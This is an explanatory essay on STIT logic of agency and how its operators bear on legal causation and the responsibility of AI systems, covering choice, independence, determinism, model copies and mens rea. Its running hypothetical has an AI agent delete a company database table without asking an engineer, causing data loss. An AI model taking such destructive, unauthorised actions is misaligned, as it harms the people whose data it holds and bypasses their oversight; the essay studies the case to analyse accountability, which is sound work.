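# STIT logic, legal causation and the responsibility of AI systems for outcomes they guarantee

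## What does it mean in STIT to see to something?

STIT logic is a family of formal logics for reasoning about agents and their choices. STIT is short for "seeing to it that", and the central sentence of any STIT logic has the form "agent a sees to it that A". Here A can be any statement about the world, such as that a door is shut, that a payment has gone through, or that a town has no power. Roughly, a sees to it that A when a's choice guarantees A and A was not going to be true anyway.

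Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea of seeing to something to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. In 1969 Brian Chellas published what Belnap takes to be the first logic of agency with an explicit theory of meaning. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced STIT in a 1988 paper, and Ming Xu worked out axioms for it in the 1990s. Two books published in 2001 set out the standard theory: one by Belnap, Perloff and Xu, the other by John Horty, who extended the logic to groups and tied it to obligation. Computer scientists have since applied STIT to artificial agents. For example, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) relies on translating Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of a system that learns from rewards, into STIT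 models, which can be used to check whether the system does what it ought to do.

STIT logic might also be useful after something has gone wrong. If an AI system wipes a set of records, investigators will want to know whether the system was responsible for the loss. With STIT, they can ask precisely whether the system's choice guaranteed the loss and whether the loss could have failed to happen. Whether a yes to both amounts to responsibility depends on how the logic defines its terms and on what "responsible" means.

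### Three senses of "responsible"

A person can be responsible for a result simply because they brought it about. Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, calls this causal responsibility and applies it regardless of what the agent believed or intended. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may be causally responsible for the resulting collision.

Whether the driver deserves blame is a separate question, although in everyday speech "responsible" often means deserving blame. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) defines an agent as responsible for a state of affairs if its degree of involvement warrants blame or praise under some system of norms. Bringing about the result is then one component of responsibility, along with what the agent knew, what it intended and what it ought to have done.

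A person can also be responsible in the sense of owing compensation. Rong and Ding (2025) touch on this in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, where they remark that someone who is owed a duty may have a claim to compensation if the other person breaks it. A person can be responsible in this sense without being responsible in either of the other two. For example, an employer may have to pay for damage that an employee did, even though the employer neither did the damage nor was at fault.

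Basic STIT is a theory of what agents bring about. It has no terms for blame or compensation, so showing in the logic that an agent saw to an outcome does not settle whether the agent is to blame or whether compensation is owed.

An incident review is an inquiry after a harmful or unexpected event, such as an outage or data loss. It establishes what happened, why, and what should change.

### Moments, histories and choices

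Take an AI agent that maintains a company's database. At noon it can delete a table or ask an engineer first. At 12:05 an automatic job tries to load the latest backup copy into a fresh table, and the load may work or fail. Suppose also that the delete command cannot misfire, and that nobody answers the agent's question before 12:10. Four kinds of history then run through noon:

| History | The agent at noon | The backup at 12:05 | Original table gone at 12:10? | Data lost at 12:10? |
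|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | deletes | works | yes | no |
| h2 | deletes | fails | yes | yes |
| h3 | asks | works | no | no |
| h4 | asks | fails | no | no |

On h4 the backup fails and nothing is lost, because the original table still stands.

STIT represents this as a tree. The trunk forks at noon into one branch for deleting and one for asking, and each branch forks again at 12:05. A *moment* is a point at which the tree may branch. A *history* is one complete course of events, a single path from the root to a tip. Branches never rejoin, so each moment has one past but may have many futures.

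Since the future is open, a statement about it can be true on one history and false on another at the same moment. At noon, "The data will be lost by 12:10" is true on h2 and false on the other three histories. STIT therefore evaluates every statement at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that passes through m. A statement is *settled* at m if it is true at m on every history through m, whatever anyone chooses. At noon it is settled that a backup copy exists, but not that the data will survive, because the data is lost on h2.

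A *choice* is one of the options open to an agent at a moment, and STIT represents it as the set of histories that remain possible if the agent takes it. Here the agent can delete, which is the option {h1, h2}, or ask, which is {h3, h4}. An agent's options at a moment partition the histories through it, so each history belongs to exactly one option. An agent may have only one option, which contains all of these histories. Belnap calls such a choice vacuous and suggests that most of us are in that position most of the time, and certainly when asleep.

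Nothing in the definition is psychological, despite the word "choice". Canavotto notes that STIT uses "action" and "choice" interchangeably, and that neither word refers to the agent's intentions or any process of deciding. Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, likewise points out that an agent's causal ability in STIT leaves out desire, awareness and purpose.

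Choices must meet two conditions, one of which is called "no choice between undivided histories". Histories h1 and h2 do not divide until 12:05, so any option at noon that contains one must also contain the other. The agent can choose at noon to delete, but not to delete and have the backup work, because that difference does not exist yet.

The other condition, the *independence of agents*, is that any combination of the agents' simultaneous choices is possible. Formally, however we pick one option for each agent at a moment, at least one history must lie in all the options picked. Suppose an administrator, rather than chance, determines whether the load works. At noon the administrator can pause the load job, in which case the load is sure to fail, or leave it running, in which case it is sure to work. The administrator's options are {h2, h4} and {h1, h3}. Each of them overlaps with each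 of the AI agent's options in exactly one history, so independence holds. It would not hold if the agent's deleting removed, at that same moment, the administrator's option of leaving the job running.

STIT also defines choices for groups. A group's choice consists of the histories that its members' choices have in common. In this version of the case, if the agent deletes while the administrator pauses the job, only h2 remains, so together they guarantee that the data are lost, although neither guarantees it alone.

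Independence is a substantial and contested assumption. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, describe two people in front of a door too narrow for both. Each can walk through if the other stands still, but they cannot both walk through at once. Herzig et al. think independence is acceptable for choosing or trying, since both people can try, but less so for completed actions. Belnap and Perloff defended it on causal grounds. As Sergot (2021) reports their view in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, one agent's options can depend on another's choice only if that choice lies in the causal past, and simultaneous choices do not lie in each other's past. If the agent locks the administrator out at 11:59, the administrator has fewer options at noon, but independence still holds at noon.

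The independence condition implies that no agent can see to it that another agent, choosing at the same moment, sees to anything. Suppose a's choice guaranteed that b sees to A. By independence, a's choice is compatible with every option b has, so every one of b's options would have to guarantee A. But then A is true on every history through the moment, which means it was already settled and nobody saw to it. Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, finds this consequence bizarre and suggests that the condition may have to be dropped. Most versions of STIT keep it, and it matters again in cases where somebody else could have stepped in.

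### Guaranteeing an outcome, and making a difference to it

H(m) is the set of histories through moment m, and Choice(a, m, h) is the option that agent a takes at m on history h.

- *Settled*: □A is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every h′ in H(m).
- *Chellas operator*: [a cstit]A is true at m/h if A is true at m/h′ for every h′ in Choice(a, m, h).
- *Deliberative operator*: [a dstit]A is true at m/h if [a cstit]A is true there and □A is not.

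The Chellas operator requires only that the agent's action guarantee the outcome. Rong and Ding give the plainest explanation, which is that the action rules out every world in which the outcome fails. In his 1969 version, Chellas spoke of the worlds "under the control of" an agent, or responsive to its action, and Belnap complained that nobody had made clear what that relation was. One answer is to group histories into sets according to the agent's choices.

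A definition of seeing to something that requires only a guarantee is too broad. Whatever is settled is true on every history, and therefore on every history in any option. Under the Chellas operator, then, every agent sees to everything inevitable. By deleting the table, our agent would see to it that a backup copy existed at noon and that two and two make four. Chellas himself came to accept this objection, writing in his 1992 paper that it is hard to believe that agents are accountable for whatever must be the case.

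The deliberative operator removes the problem by adding a second clause, which requires that the outcome could have failed to occur. Franz von Kutschera proposed the operator in 1986, and Horty proposed it independently in 1989. *The deliberative stit* (Belnap and Horty 1995) gives the standard treatment. The name alludes to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about what could be otherwise. The deliberative and Chellas operators are interdefinable, since [a cstit]A holds exactly when either [a dstit]A or □A does. Logicians often prefer to calculate with the Chellas operator because its axioms are simpler. The deliberative operator is the natural one for questions of responsibility, and "sees to it" refers to this operator unless another is named.

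The second clause requires only that A be false on some history through the moment. If A is true throughout the option the agent took, that history must lie in one of the agent's other options. So some other choice would have allowed A to be false, though it need not have guaranteed that A was false.

van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, read the basic operator as "agent i chooses to ensure". The reading is handy so long as "chooses" keeps its thin meaning.

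Ability needs little further definition. An agent is able to see to A at a moment if at least one of its options there would guarantee A. In STIT, a lucky success is therefore no evidence of ability, because the agent must have an option in which A holds on every history.

An agent refrains from seeing to A if it sees to it that it does not see to A. When the AI agent asks first, it refrains from deleting the table in this sense, because the option it chooses excludes the deletion and its other option would have brought it about. Belnap contrasts refraining with merely not doing. You did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but you did not refrain from it either, because you made no choice not to.

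### What the agent saw to

Suppose the agent deletes the table and the backup fails. The actual history is then h2, and the data are gone at 12:10. Which of the following did the agent see to?

| Outcome | True on | Does deleting guarantee it? | Settled at noon? | Did the agent see to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original table is gone | h1, h2 | yes | no | yes |
| The data are lost | h2 | no | no | no |
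| Either the backup works or the data are lost | h1, h2, h3 | yes | no | yes |
| A backup copy existed at noon | all four | yes | yes | no |

Both clauses hold for the deletion of the table. The table is gone on h1 and h2, the only histories in the option the agent took, and it still exists on h3 and h4. The guarantee fails for the loss of the data, because the data are recovered on h1, which is in the same option. So by deleting, the agent saw to it that the table was gone, but not that the data were lost, even though they were lost and would not have been if it had asked. A lawyer applying the but-for test would ask whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, and so would count the deletion as a cause of the loss.

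A reviewer might find the "either/or" outcome in the table most useful. It fails only on h4, where the backup fails and the data survive in the original table. By deleting, the agent made sure that the data would be lost unless the backup worked. It saw to it that the data were exposed to loss, though not that they were lost, and this is true even on h1, where everything ended well.

Had the agent asked, it would have seen to it that the data survived. The data survive on both h3 and h4, and their survival was not already settled, because they are lost on h2. So at noon the agent could guarantee the data's survival, but it had no option that would have guaranteed their loss.

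Sergot gives an example with the same structure. An agent moves a precious vase outdoors, where it will get wet if it rains, and it rains. The agent saw to it that the vase was outdoors, but did not see to it that the vase got wet, because the vase might have stayed dry. In a variant, the agent throws the vase out of a window and it breaks, though it might not have. Again, the agent did not see to it that the vase broke. Most people would say that the agent broke the vase, so the guarantee that STIT requires is stricter than the everyday idea of breaking something.

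The verdict thus depends on which outcome one asks about, and a change of wording alone does not alter it. Herzig and colleagues list this as a principle common to all STIT logics, under which equivalent descriptions get the same verdict. If Zorro and Don Diego are one man, and "Zorro is dead" is the same proposition as "Don Diego is dead", then whoever sees to Zorro's death sees to Don Diego's. "The table is gone" and "the data are lost" get different verdicts because they are true on different sets of histories.

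An agent who sees to an outcome does not always see to its logical consequences. In Belnap's example, someone who bandages a wounded man sees to it that a wounded man has a bandage, but not that anyone is wounded. The first outcome implies the second, but the wound was settled before the helper arrived. This inference is valid for the Chellas operator but not for the deliberative one. So a reviewer who shows that a system saw to some complex state of affairs has not shown that it saw to each part.

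The facts about the backup matter as much as the choice of outcome. Suppose the copy was already corrupt at noon, so that no load could have succeeded. Then h1 and h3 do not run through noon, and the agent's options shrink to {h2} and {h4}. Deleting guarantees that the data are lost, while asking would have saved them. The agent has therefore seen to the loss, even though the command and the result are the same as before. This holds whether or not the agent knew, or could have known, about the corruption. A reviewer applying the definition has to find out which futures were open at the moment of choice, and so has to investigate the backup as well as the agent.

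### Looking back from the result

The deliberative operator is evaluated at the moment of choice and concerns what the choice guarantees about a future that is still open. An incident review, however, starts from a result that has already occurred. Belnap and Perloff's original operator of 1988, now known as the *achievement* operator, suits such a review better, because the idea behind it is that an agent's earlier choice guarantees a present fact.

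To state it, Belnap needs a clock that runs across histories, so that one can compare how things stand at 12:10 on h2 with how they stand at 12:10 on h3. Given such a clock, the agent has seen to A, as things stand at the present moment, if there was an earlier moment w that meets two conditions:

1. *Positive condition.* A is true at the present clock time on every history in the option that the agent took at w.
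2. *Negative condition.* A is false at the present clock time on at least one history through w.

Logicians call the moment w the *witness*. At 12:10 on h2, noon is a witness to the missing table, because at that time the table is gone on h1 and h2 but still there on h3. For the lost data, noon fails the positive condition because the data is not lost on h1. The agent made no other relevant choice, so the loss has no witness and the agent did not achieve it.

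The two operators agree here, and Chellas's analysis shows why. He breaks the older achievement operator down into two conditions: at some earlier time, the agent's choice guaranteed that A would hold now, and it was not then settled that A would hold now. These are the deliberative operator's conditions, applied at an earlier moment to whether A would hold now. The achievement operator also requires identifying that moment.

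Chellas also proved that a true achievement sentence has exactly one witness. Suppose there were two, an earlier w1 and a later w2. The choice at w1 guaranteed A for 12:10, and every history still open at w2 lies inside the option taken at w1. So by w2, A was bound to hold at 12:10 whatever anyone did, and w2 fails the negative condition. The same argument shows that if two agents have both seen to the same present fact, they did so at the same moment.

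The uniqueness of the witness, the moment at which an agent sees to an outcome, helps when reviewing an AI agent's log. The log may run to hundreds of steps, but if the agent saw to the outcome at all, it did so at only one of them. Suppose the agent schedules a deletion at 11:50 that nobody can stop, and the job runs at noon. The witness is 11:50, and nothing the agent did at noon counts. If the agent could still have cancelled the job at 11:55 but let it run, the choice at 11:50 did not guarantee the deletion, since some histories in that option contain a cancellation. The witness is then 11:55, when the agent let its last chance to cancel go by. Chellas is somewhat uneasy about uniqueness because it means that not even the agent can later overturn a choice that counts as a witness. This is less worrying given that a choice counts as a witness only if nobody, including the agent, can still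 undo the result.

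## Can an AI system make the choices STIT requires?

The database example assumed that at noon the AI agent could either delete the table or ask an engineer. STIT has no way to test this assumption. Whoever builds the model specifies the options, and the definitions then determine the verdict. Few people would dispute such a list of options for a human engineer, but it is less clear that a program has any options. Belnap left the logic of computer programs out of his survey of agency partly because he thought programs act only in the wide, "mechanical" sense in which starter motors do.

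### Three ways to model the choice

In the version of the case where the backup was already corrupt at noon, the data are lost if the agent deletes the table and survive if it asks. Suppose the agent runs on a language model, a program that computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A sampler then picks one using a random number generator. Given the model's input up to noon, the probability was 97% for deleting and 3% for asking. The agent deleted the table. Did it see to the loss of the data?

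One approach identifies the agent's options from its tools. The agent had a working delete command and a working message channel, so it had two options. Deleting guaranteed the loss and asking would have prevented it, so the agent saw to the loss. A reviewer can establish all this from a list of permissions, but the approach attributes options too generously. A one-line script that deletes the table every day at noon would have the same two options if it had access to the message channel, even though nothing in the script could make it send a message.

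A stricter approach counts only the outputs that the system could have sampled. Both deleting and asking qualify here, but the verdict now depends on whether the random draw between them counts as the agent's own choice. If it does, the verdict stays the same. If the draw is a chance event, the agent has only one option, which contains both histories and so guarantees neither deleting nor asking. Engineers can also turn sampling off, so that the system always selects the most probable output. Asking, which has a probability of 3%, is then no longer possible.

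The remaining approach looks at the policy, the standing way of responding that the model learned in training. With sampling off, this policy produces a deletion whenever the model reads this text. The agent's choice at noon is therefore vacuous and the loss is already settled, so the agent did not see to the loss. Any real choice was made earlier, by the people who trained or deployed the system. They probably did not see to the loss either, because it was not yet settled whether the system would ever work with a corrupt backup. At most they saw to it that the system would delete the table if it ever read such text.

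| How one models the choice | The agent's options at noon | Guaranteed the loss? | Loss settled? | Saw to the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the tools allow | delete; ask | yes | no | yes |
| Outputs it could have sampled, draw counted as the agent's | delete; ask | yes | no | yes |
| Outputs it could have sampled, draw counted as chance | one option containing both | no | no | no |
| Policy fixed by training, sampling off | delete only | yes | yes | no |

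The agent deletes the table and the data disappear in every row. A reviewer who reports that the system "saw to" the loss therefore has to state which model of choice the verdict is based on.

### When only one output is possible

The last row of the table leads to a general objection. The computation has only one possible result once we fix the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its input, and the random seed (the number from which the random number generator derives all the others). Small differences in how hardware orders its arithmetic can change the result in practice, but they hardly give the system a choice.

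In STIT terms, the agent's only option then contains every history through the moment, so anything its choice guarantees was already settled, and the agent sees to nothing. This holds even if other things are not yet settled, such as what administrators will choose or whether backups will load.

Some philosophers hold a similar view of agency in general. According to Clarke's *Agency and Incompatibilism*, Helen Steward argues that a deterministic world could contain no agents, not even cows or spiders. A comparable result follows from STIT's definitions alone.

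One reply is to leave the seed out of the description. If the moment at noon includes the weights and the input but not the seed, both deleting and asking are possible on the tree. Engineers often think of sampling this way, but the reply has three problems. First, Belnap meant the tree to represent what is objectively possible, so if the server fixed the seed at 11:00, the two histories divided then, whatever the modeller leaves out. Second, the draw may not be the agent's. Sergot quotes Ming Xu's requirement that it be exclusively up to the agent whether a possible choice comes about, and it is hard to see how a number from a generator meets it. Third, whether the agent sees to anything depends on the sampling setting. The agent sees to nothing when sampling is off but sees to every deletion it carries out once there is a trace of randomness, though it may behave almost identically in both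 cases.

Christian List has a more ambitious reply, which he first developed for human beings. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2011, final version 2014) describes the world at two levels. A physical history assigns a complete physical state to each point in time. Determinism means that any two physical histories that agree up to some time also agree at all later times. An *agential* state is coarser and includes only what a good theory of human action would mention, such as the agent's beliefs, desires and surroundings. Many physical states can realise the same agential state. A mapping σ takes each physical state to the agential state it realises, and so turns each physical history into an agential one.

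Two physical histories may differ from the start while σ maps them to the same agential states until noon and to different ones afterwards. The agential histories then branch at noon, although the physical histories never branch. List concludes that an agent can have real alternatives in a physically deterministic world. His model fits STIT well because it also consists of branching histories, and he cites Belnap's work as a more developed version of the idea.

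Two runs of the database agent with different seeds would be an example. In both, the agent has read that the disk is nearly full, aims to free some space and believes that a good backup exists. One run ends in a deletion and the other in a question. A programmer sees two computations, each of which could go only one way, while at the agential level there is one situation with two possible continuations. Even with sampling off, a stray comma in the input might change the agent's action from one to the other, and the comma would not appear in any explanation in terms of beliefs and aims.

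List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, extends the argument to machines. When we explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, we assume that the agent had options, weighed them and took one. If this is the best explanation of what an AI system does, List thinks we should accept that the system had options. He excludes chess computers and thermostats because a mechanical explanation of them works equally well and is simpler.

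This restriction deals with the one-line script, but it makes a system's alternatives depend on how we can explain it. If researchers found an easy mechanical explanation of a language model's outputs, its alternatives would seem to disappear even though the model had not changed. List accepts a similar risk for people, allowing in his earlier paper that new science might force us to give up his view of human free will.

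Other philosophers reject List's separation of the two levels. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a simple probabilistic model, built on assumptions to which he thinks List is committed, to argue that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agential level. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* presents a case in which physical information bears on what an agent can do. The main question is whether one may ignore such information when asking what was possible. Reviewers of a person's choice have little temptation to use it, because nobody has a complete physical description of a brain. But an AI system's log may contain the seed, and a reviewer who leaves it out needs a reason.

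Still, people face the same difficulty. If physics is deterministic, the engineer who gave the agent its permissions also had only one physically possible future. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that older defences of the ability to do otherwise deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and that many philosophers find these denials too much to accept. Chance may not help either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* points out about people. The problem resembles the one with the sampler, since a random event in a person's brain seems no more up to that person than the seed is up to the model. As List observes, judges do not ask whether a defendant could have broken the laws of nature, but they do distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. Determinism is easier to demonstrate in a model,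 because engineers can rerun it with the same seed and nobody can repeat a person's decision under identical conditions, but this difference in evidence does not show that the person had more alternatives.

Researchers who want a usable definition of responsibility often assume, without argument, that an AI system can choose between actions. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) represents what a system does by a variable that ranges over its possible actions, and assumes that the system controls the variable's value whenever it is running successfully. The paper does not argue that the system could have acted otherwise in the sense philosophers dispute, and says only that the control condition can take a more mundane form for current AI.

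His formalism makes the assumption easier to accept than it would be in STIT, because he works with causal models, which are sets of equations that determine the value of each variable from the values of others. To find out what would have happened if the agent had asked, one sets the action variable to "ask" and recalculates the variables that depend on it, even if the weights and the seed made asking impossible. In STIT the alternative has to lie on a history through the moment, so a reviewer who borrows Beckers's assumption is in effect using the tool-based model of choice. The assumption is also limited to cases of "running successfully", so it does not apply if the agent deleted the table because of a bug in the program that passes on its commands. Incident reviews deal with many failures of that kind.

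### Copies of one model

Companies often run many copies of a model at once. Suppose that two copies with the same weights, instructions and input each manage one replica of a table, and that the data are lost only if both copies delete their replicas. Independence of agents requires all four combinations of their choices to be possible. With sampling off, the copies always do the same thing, so the two combinations in which only one copy deletes its replica are impossible.

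Whether this violates independence depends on the answer to the determinism objection. If each copy has only one option, the two options are compatible and independence holds trivially. If each copy draws its own seed, all four combinations can occur, so independence also holds. With a 97% chance of deletion, the copies would act differently in just under 6% of runs, but a far smaller figure would also suffice, because independence requires only that every combination be possible. Independence fails if we treat the model's choice as open but the copies cannot differ, for instance because they share an unknown seed. The tree then has only two histories, one in which both copies delete and one in which both ask.

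On this tree, the first copy's option of deleting contains only the history on which both copies delete, so by deleting it guarantees the loss. The same is true of the other copy. Strangely, then, each copy saw to the loss on its own, although each needed the other's deletion to destroy the data, and each also saw to it that the other deleted. With separate seeds, neither copy guarantees the loss, and only the pair sees to it.

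Belnap and Perloff's causal defence of independence does not work for the copies, because their common origin rules out some combinations of choices even though they do not influence each other.

Sergot gives an example of how such models can mislead. A man on a high building may jump, which is certain to kill him, and an onlooker may scream, but only if he jumps. If we treat the jump and the scream as simultaneous, the onlooker who screams has seen to the man's death, because he dies on every history on which she screams. The model captures that a scream never occurs without a jump, but not which caused the other. Sergot concludes that STIT does not model causal dependence. He can repair this model by putting the jump first, so that the death is already settled when the onlooker screams. The case of the copies is harder to repair because neither acts first. One could add an earlier moment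 that fixes what both will do, but each copy would then have only one option at noon, and the determinism objection would apply again.

### Which unit is the agent?

It might seem better to count the two copies as one agent. STIT does not settle whether they are one, but Belnap postulates that agents never split or merge. This postulate causes no trouble for people, but it is awkward for software because software can be copied.

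If the agent is the model itself, meaning the trained weights, correlation between copies is no longer a problem, because one agent is acting in several places. But the weights alone are a file, without the tools or access needed to delete a table. Such an agent's choices would also be very odd, because deleting a table for one customer and drafting a letter for another at the same moment would be parts of a single option.

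A running copy is closer to what a reviewer investigates, since it has its own input and log. However, an operator can duplicate a running copy at 11:58 and let both continue, which Belnap's postulate forbids. Suppose instead that the first agent ended at 11:58 and two new ones began. If the first had scheduled an unstoppable deletion at 11:50, neither new agent would have seen to the deletion, although both would have the record of scheduling it in their input.

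List attributes free will to the whole AI system and not to the computer that implements it, much as we attribute free will to a person and not to a brain. On this view, the model's tools and instructions are plausibly part of the agent. Including the tools is useful in practice because they determine the agent's options, and an agent without permission to delete cannot choose to delete. But we then have to decide where the agent ends. If an operator wrote "free up space without asking" at 11:00, that instruction may be part of the agent that acted at noon, or it may be an earlier choice by someone else that left the agent with nothing to choose.

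When reviewing a single incident, it is probably most useful to treat one running copy of the model, together with its tools and instructions, as the agent, because only then is the list of options at the moment of choice definite. If the same incident, such as a deletion, occurred at forty companies, the reviewer would also have reason to examine the model those companies share.

### Thin agency and moral agency

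In STIT, an agent is anything that has a set of options at each moment. This is a very thin notion of agency. Philosophers disagree about how far an AI system that satisfies it, or even a somewhat richer notion, is from being a moral agent.

List's richer notion requires intentional agency (acting on something like beliefs and goals), alternatives to choose from, and control, meaning that the system's beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. In 2025 Neuroscience News reported a study by the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela, who found that two generative AI agents met all three conditions. According to the article, such autonomy may shift moral accountability from developers to the AI agents.

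List himself does not go that far. He regards free will in his sense as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires the capacity for moral thought. Many animals arguably choose and control what they do without having this capacity. A 2026 critique of List, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, sets a stricter condition even for free will in a strong sense. The agent must be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. The paper holds that this takes consciousness and the kind of emotions involved in holding people responsible, which current AI systems lack.

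*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what it means to hold someone responsible. A responsible person is a fitting target for praise, anger or punishment, and directing these at something they cannot affect is pointless. They cannot affect current AI systems, so the chapter concludes that calling these systems morally responsible would be absurd. It allows that this could change, but not through a capacity for pain alone, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold them responsible for knocking over vases.

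None of this affects whether the database agent had options at noon. An agent can have two actions open to it even if it feels nothing and punishing it may be pointless. Martela's critics argue that options and control are not enough for accountability, and they seem to be right. List's three conditions don't explain why blame would be a fitting response.

Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026), in *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, argue that the moral properties an algorithm seems to have belong to the way people have designed it and use it. They therefore examine the whole system of people, software and hardware, rather than the machine alone, and trace what each part contributed to the outcome. They can assign a program this "functional responsibility" without implying that it is a moral agent.

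Beckers also separates responsibility from blame, but he still assigns responsibility to the AI system. In his account, blame requires responsibility, but an agent can be responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. He still calls this moral responsibility, and it requires more than control. The action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed that it could avoid responsibility by acting differently.

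## How does STIT get from agency to responsibility?

Unlike Beckers, logicians who build responsibility on STIT usually start from just two requirements, authorship and an alternative, and argue that the deliberative operator supplies both:

1. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if it is the author of that outcome.
2. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if another choice would have left room for the outcome to fail.
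3. An agent whose choice guarantees an outcome is its author.
4. If a choice guarantees an outcome that was not settled, another choice would have left room for it to fail.
5. So an agent that sees to an outcome meets both requirements.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest because premises 1 and 2 give only necessary conditions for responsibility. An agent can meet both without being responsible, so whether STIT "grounds" responsibility depends on what "grounds" means.

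It could mean that an agent is responsible only for outcomes it saw to. The argument does not show this, because an agent may be the author of an outcome without guaranteeing it. In the first version of the database case, the agent deleted the table and the backup then happened to fail, so the agent did not see to the loss. Yet few reviewers would say it bore no responsibility.

A more plausible claim, premise 3, is that seeing to an outcome suffices for having brought it about. Even this claim depends on a well-built model. In Sergot's example, an onlooker who screams "sees to" a man's death if the model puts her scream and his jump at the same moment.

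The strongest claim is that seeing to an outcome is enough for blame. The corrupt backup is a counterexample, since the agent sees to the loss even if the copy passed every check available to the agent.

Everyday talk of blame does not separate these claims. *Individual and Collective Responsibility* discusses an example from the philosopher Peter French, who argued that one can say without contradiction that Charles Manson is to blame for the Tate and LaBianca murders, that he cannot be blamed, and that we blame him all the same. Here "is to blame" makes a causal claim, "cannot be blamed" means that blame would be unwarranted, and "we blame him" reports how people feel. The deliberative operator is relevant only to the causal claim.

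### Guilty acts and guilty minds

Criminal lawyers separate the guilty act (*actus reus*) from the guilty mind (*mens rea*) and usually require both. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) adds knowledge and obligation to STIT so that it can express the levels of culpability in American criminal law. A person can do harm purposefully, knowingly (certain of the result), recklessly (aware of the danger) or negligently (unaware of what a reasonable person would have noticed). Under strict liability, the person's state of mind is irrelevant.

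Broersen explains the levels by the excuses they allow. "I meant no harm" is an excuse if a rule forbids only purposeful harm, but not if it forbids knowing harm. "I didn't realise" is no excuse for negligence, and strict liability allows no excuse based on state of mind. The act must also be voluntary. Someone thrown off a building who lands on another person has not committed a guilty act, even if he knew he would hit them. An AI agent is in a similar position if a bug in the surrounding program issues a delete command in its name.

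Broersen left out purposeful harm because his logic had no operator for intention. Ramírez Abarca adds one in *Logics of Responsibility* (2023). He credits Broersen with dividing responsibility into three categories: causal, informational (which adds knowledge) and motivational (which adds intention). Each has an active form, for contributions, and a passive form, for omissions. In the formulas below, [a]A is short for [a cstit]A, and ◇A means that A is true on at least one history through the moment. KA means that the agent knows A, and IA means that the agent intends A.

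| Category and form | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, active | [a]A ∧ ◇[a]¬A | The agent guaranteed A and could have guaranteed the opposite |
| Causal, passive | A ∧ ◇[a]¬A | A happened, and the agent could have guaranteed the opposite |
| Informational, active | K[a]A ∧ ◇K[a]¬A | The agent knowingly guaranteed A and could have knowingly prevented it |
| Informational, passive | A ∧ K¬[a]¬A ∧ ◇K[a]¬A | A happened, the agent knew it was not preventing A, and it could have knowingly done so |
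| Motivational, active | K[a]A ∧ I[a]A ∧ ◇K[a]¬A | The agent guaranteed A knowingly and intentionally, and could have knowingly prevented it |
| Motivational, passive | A ∧ K¬[a]¬A ∧ I¬[a]¬A ∧ ◇K[a]¬A | A happened, the agent knowingly and intentionally did not prevent it, and it could have knowingly done so |

Motivational responsibility implies informational responsibility, which implies causal responsibility. In every category the active form implies the passive one.

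Suppose A is the loss of the data and the backup is corrupt. An agent that deletes the table is causally responsible in the active form, because deleting guarantees the loss and asking guarantees that the data survives. If the agent knew that the backup was corrupt and that asking would save the data, it is also informationally responsible. It is motivationally responsible only if it also intended the loss. An agent that wanted to free space and accepted the loss as a side effect arguably did not intend it.

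The passive form applies to the original case, where the backup might have worked. The agent did not guarantee the loss, but it is passively responsible because the loss happened and asking would have prevented it.

An earlier version of the logic shows why the clause about preventing A matters. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) defines passive causal responsibility as A ∧ ¬[a]¬A, meaning that A happened and the agent did not guarantee not-A. But if A happened, nobody guaranteed not-A, so the second condition adds nothing. Under this definition, every agent would be passively responsible for everything that happens, including what was inevitable.

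The thesis also sketches formulas for the levels of *mens rea*. For negligence, Ramírez Abarca introduces a second, "reasonable" agent who would have known that the harm was forbidden and that the act would lead to it. His formula for recklessness is odder because it requires the act to make the harm certain, although the agent need only believe that it might. This excludes the ordinary case of recklessness, in which someone knowingly takes a risk that might not have led to harm. The database agent that relies on a doubtful backup is therefore not reckless about losing the data, though one could apply the formula to exposing the data to loss, which the deletion did guarantee.

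### Could the agent have guaranteed the opposite?

The deliberative operator requires only that A could have been false. Ramírez Abarca sets the stronger condition that the agent could have guaranteed that A was false. Suppose a disk is failing and an attempted repair would save its data nine times out of ten. The agent wipes the disk instead. The agent saw to the loss, because wiping guarantees it and a repair might have saved the data. But no option guaranteed that the data would survive, so on Ramírez Abarca's definitions the agent is not responsible for the loss in any category or form.

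Ramírez Abarca gives the example of a gambler who knowingly loses by forfeiting a bet. He could have bet on heads or tails, but he did not know which would win, so he could not have knowingly won and is not informationally responsible for losing. Ramírez Abarca calls this policy "leniency on blameworthy agents". He adopted it mainly because it makes the active form imply the passive one, and he invites readers to try weaker conditions. A weaker condition seems better for incident reviews, since an agent that gives up a 90% chance of saving the data should not escape responsibility just because the chance was not 100%.

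Under the stronger condition, an actively responsible agent is also the only one who guarantees the outcome. Suppose agent a has an option that guarantees ¬A, and another agent b has one that guarantees A. Independence means they could take both options at once, which would make A both true and false. So if a could have guaranteed ¬A, nobody else could have guaranteed A.

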